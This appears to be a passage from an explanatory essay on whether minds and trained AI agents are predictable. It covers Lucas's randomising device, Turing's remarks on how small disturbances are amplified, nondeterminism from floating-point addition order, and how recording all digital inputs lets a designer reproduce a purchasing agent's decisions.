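In Lucas's model of the mind, a randomising device may choose only among permitted steps. It may pick which theorem to prove, for example, but it can't make the machine "prove" something false. A designer who builds a purchasing agent this way can predict that it will choose a supplier from the approved list, but not which one. For a trained agent, that prediction holds only if ordinary code enforces the list and the agent has no other way to place an order.

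### Sensitivity to the physical world

In 1950 Turing thought that brains and digital computers respond differently to small disturbances. He wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Similarly, a small error in what is known about the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to what happens next in the nervous system. A digital computer moves between a limited number of distinct states and doesn't amplify errors in this way.

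Small disturbances affect digital machines and brains differently. Suppose a circuit treats any voltage below 0.5 as 0 and any voltage above it as 1. If interference lowers a signal from 1 volt to 0.9, the circuit still treats it as 1 and outputs 1 volt, so the disturbance disappears instead of growing. A neuron close to firing has no such protection, and Lucas thinks a cosmic ray might be enough to set it off.

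The difference is less clear in large trained systems. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the usual format for decimals, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When many processors share the work, the order can depend on which of them finishes first. If two words are almost equally likely to come next, a difference this small can change which one the system chooses, and the rest of the email may then be different too. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions, but this usually slows the system down.

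They can't protect the agent from the world in the same way, because it has to respond to the world to do its job. A supplier's van may break down, or an email may arrive a second after the agent has placed its order. Small causes outside the machine can have large effects on what it buys, as they can for the clerk. Aaronson points out that such sensitivity doesn't rule out good probabilities, since forecasters can arguably give reliable probabilities for the weather even though it is chaotic.

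The agent's designer still has one advantage over the clerk's manager. Everything that reaches the agent from outside is digital data, so she can record all of it, including when each item arrived. Nobody can make a complete record of what the clerk saw, heard and felt before he placed an order. With the recording and the random numbers, the designer can reproduce an order that surprised her and find out which email it depended on. But she can make the recording only after the emails have arrived.
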